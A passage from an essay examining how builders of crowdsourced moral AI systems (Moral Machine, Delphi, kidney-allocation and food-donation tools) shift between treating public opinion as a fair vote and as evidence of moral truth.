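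The difficult premise is that people are usually right. Testing it requires already knowing some of the right answers. Baum points out that these can't come from the crowd, because the crowd's views would then be better only by the crowd's own standard. Testing the premise therefore takes a moral standard from elsewhere, and designers who appeal to the crowd were often hoping to avoid choosing one. Baum leaves open whether crowds do well by any such standard.

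One reasonable check is how often the crowd agrees with the moral judgments that seem most certain. A crowd that failed it would be useless, but passing wouldn't show much about disputed questions, just as a student's arithmetic score is weak evidence of their ability in calculus. ETHICS uses deliberately easy scenarios, so it could show that workers know stealing is wrong, but not whether they're right about euthanasia.

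The preference argument also depends on an "ought", that people ought to accept the result of a fair vote. No vote can establish this, since anyone who doubts it will also doubt the result of that vote. But the principle is more modest than a complete theory of who should die in a crash, and people who disagree about crashes can still accept it.

### Where the builders changed arguments

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the preference argument, but they also say their approach could give "preliminary guidance" on some of the questions ethicists face. Knowing what 1.3 million people prefer would help an ethicist answer a moral question only if those preferences were evidence of the answer.

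Their remark that noise cancels out when they combine the voters' models is easier to defend. It may mean only that random errors in people's answers cancel, leaving a better estimate of what they prefer, which requires no moral truth. The line they quote from Conitzer and colleagues about washing out moral mistakes does require one. Conitzer and colleagues also move from a claim that requires no moral truth to one that does. They first say that a moral AI needn't "dictate one true answer" when people disagree. It could follow one group's values, let models of many people vote, or use only the values that everyone shares. Two pages later, they make the claim about mistakes.

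In the original Moral Machine study, Awad and colleagues can forecast public reaction without either argument. They need at least one of the two to justify their closing hope for machines that "unerringly follow" people's moral preferences.

The Delphi paper shifts from describing moral opinions to treating them as evidence of what is right. Jiang and colleagues release the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments as correct, but a few paragraphs earlier they treat other models' lower scores as a sign of "limited inherent moral sense" and recommend teaching AI systems with "moral textbooks". Those scores show a lack of moral sense only if the Norm Bank is mostly right. If it just records what some Americans think, the scores show that the other models are worse at predicting those Americans' judgments.

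The builders of the two smaller systems combine the arguments more successfully, because they use them for different things. Freedman and colleagues want the public, patients and surgeons to help set the kidney weights, but want whoever sets them to consult experts about the outlook for skin cancer in remission. Doctors can check that outlook against what happens to patients, just as the ox's weight could be checked. Whether a heavy drinker should wait longer for a kidney is at least partly a question of values, so the people who have to live with the rule have a claim to be heard even if they know no more than anyone else. The food donation participants didn't separate facts from values so neatly. They gave the staff more votes on everything, including how much poverty should matter, because the staff knew more.
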